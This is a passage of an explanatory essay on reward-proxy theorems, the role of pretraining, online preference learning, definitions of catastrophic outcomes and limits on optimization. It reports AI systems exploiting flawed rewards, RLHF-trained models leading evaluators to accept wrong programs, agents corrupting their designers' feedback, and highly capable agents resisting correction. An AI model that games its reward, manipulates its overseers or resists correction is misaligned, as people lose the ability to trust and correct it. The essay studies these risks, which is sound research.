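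That argument works only for narrow categories. A broad category such as "the grid keeps running and nobody gets hurt" contains so many different outcomes that a capable agent could probably reach at least one of them in most environments. If some category is attainable half of the time, the minimum falls to 4.7 bits. Human values probably lie between these extremes, with broad patterns and many exceptions. Marklund and colleagues leave other forms of generalization to future work, so the theorem doesn't establish how many bits such values require.

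The theorem also assumes that the true reward is unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, the same researchers mention that people evolved to want oxygen on a planet that has it. If people tend to value things their environment can provide, a designer may not need to plan for every conceivable environment.

### Whether pretraining could supply the bits

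Reward models get information about what people want from pretraining as well as from human labels, since developers usually build them from language models pretrained on a huge amount of human writing. The theorem limits the total information in the proxy, wherever it comes from. Marklund and colleagues don't discuss pretraining, so applying their theorem to it is an inference.

As plain text, 2.33 million bits is about 290 kilobytes, roughly half a novel. Pretraining text could easily contain that much information about human values. Christian and colleagues found that reward models keep some of the values of the language models they start from, so this kind of information does affect their scores. The labels may mostly select among values the model has already learned to represent, which takes much less information than describing those values from scratch.

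Pretraining could also reduce the need for contingency plans. The theorem assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy contains no further information about the environment. But pretraining text describes the world as well as people's wishes, and labellers usually compare outputs that a policy produced. A reward model can therefore learn more about likely outcomes.

Pretraining makes the 300,000-bit limit a misleading estimate of how much information a reward model has about human values, but it doesn't show that the model has enough. The amount of pretraining text sets only an upper limit on the information about values it contains, and much of the text is irrelevant to values or contains errors. Reward models also inherit biases from pretraining, like the preference for "freedom" over "love". Most importantly, people write about situations they have experienced or imagined, and a very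 capable agent might produce outcomes that nobody had thought to describe. The text would then be least informative where optimization is most dangerous.

### Learning preferences as the agent acts

The theorem requires the designer to choose the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this through online preference learning, in which the agent keeps updating its objective. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings.

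In the simplified proof, the agent could wait until it knows which of the million groups it can reach, then ask the designer about that group alone. Identifying a safe outcome for certain would then take about 6.6 bits, since one outcome in 100 is safe. The proof required millions of bits because the designer had to answer for every group in advance.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) analyses a method that uses people's comparisons to repair a flawed proxy. It proves that total regret grows in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. If the total were 10 points after 100 rounds, it would be about 100 after 10,000, so the average loss per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which avoids much of the difficulty of describing what people want. A limit on total regret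 still allows large losses early, and a single mistake may be irreversible.

Asking people is useful only if they can judge the answer. In the programming experiment, evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF. An agent that influences its designer's answers could also corrupt the new information it receives. The agent would have to ask before acting, and to recognize which plans are worth asking about, it would have to find its blind spots, which is also a problem for a fixed reward model.

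### What should count as catastrophic

Developers also need to decide how much loss they can accept. Normalized regret is a poor guide because it compares an agent's result with the best and worst achievable results rather than with life without the agent. Suppose the best achievable result is worth 100 points, the worst −100, and life without the agent 10. An agent that achieves 20 doubles that value and one that achieves 0 destroys all of it, yet their normalized regrets are similar, at 0.4 and 0.5.

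In November 2026, Marklund and colleagues proposed a scale that separates these cases. It starts from baseline value, which is the expected value if nobody deploys the agent. It also uses orthogonal value, the expected value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. To make this precise, they use the simplest probability distribution over events that is independent of those preferences, where the simplest means the one that the shortest computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic if

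V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefit of human activity and other favourable conditions. A robot that knocks over a vase lowers performance slightly below the baseline, so this counts as catastrophic only for η near 0. In one example, a simple grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

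They also apply the idea to the video game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. Changing every block at random would destroy the city, but would almost certainly not produce a city of giant spiders, which a player with a phobia might consider worse than no city at all. Orthogonal value is therefore much lower than baseline value but well above the worst case. This fits the common worry that a misaligned AI would ignore what people want rather than deliberately seek the opposite.

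The definition depends somewhat on the programming language, because a distribution that is simple to describe in one language may be complicated in another. The researchers argue that this makes little difference among ordinary languages. A bigger limitation is that the definition considers only average performance. If an agent scores 20 points 90% of the time and 0 the rest, its average is 18, well above a baseline of 10. The definition wouldn't count this as catastrophic, even though the agent destroys everything one time in ten. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent would also want a limit on the probability of such an outcome.

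### Limiting optimization on principle

In their March paper, Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Some proxy, optimized by some small amount, does better than contemporary value, no matter how few bits the designer can provide. The result requires only that some policies turn out better than others that looked equally good in advance.

Suppose two policies look equally good beforehand, but one is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4. Choosing between them at random earns 0.5 on average. A proxy that identifies the better one 51% of the time raises this to 0.502. The proof uses a proxy that adds random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward, and shows that the first small increase in optimization raises the expected true reward.

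Together with the first theorem, this suggests the same rise and fall that researchers have measured with gold reward models. But the proof doesn't show where the peak is, and it concerns a specially constructed proxy. Real reward models have systematic errors, such as the bias towards longer responses, so even light optimization against one might do harm.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers need a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance when more of it will start to make results worse. Trained models never fully achieve the objective that developers set, because networks have limited capacity, data is finite and training stops before finding the best solution. The objective also never fully captures what the developers want. The paper then draws on theorems about the tails of the resulting error. High scores still tend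 to indicate good results if the error has a thinner tail than the true goal. But if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the highest scores come mostly from error, and further optimization can make results worse, in some cases without limit.

We can't measure these tails directly because nobody can write down the true goal. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction the objective leaves out. They also expect highly capable agents to resist correction, since staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The result could be an irreversible loss of human control. They suggest stopping training early to leave a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity.

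The first part of the argument shows only that some error is inevitable, and the 2ε bound means that an error that is small everywhere is harmless. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about tails. Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which is some evidence that the harmful case is not the default. But they tested scores for text, not the results of a highly capable agent acting in the world.

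Maier and colleagues are more convincing about irreversibility. When mistakes are reversible, developers can find the peak by going slightly past it and then restoring an earlier version of the policy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. They can't do this if going past it means losing control.

Even so, a safety margin is hard to set when nobody knows where the danger begins. Stopping after half the usual training might still be too late, or might needlessly give up most of the benefit. Quantilizers, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximizing a reward, avoid part of this problem because a developer can calculate the limit on their expected harm without knowing where the proxy fails.
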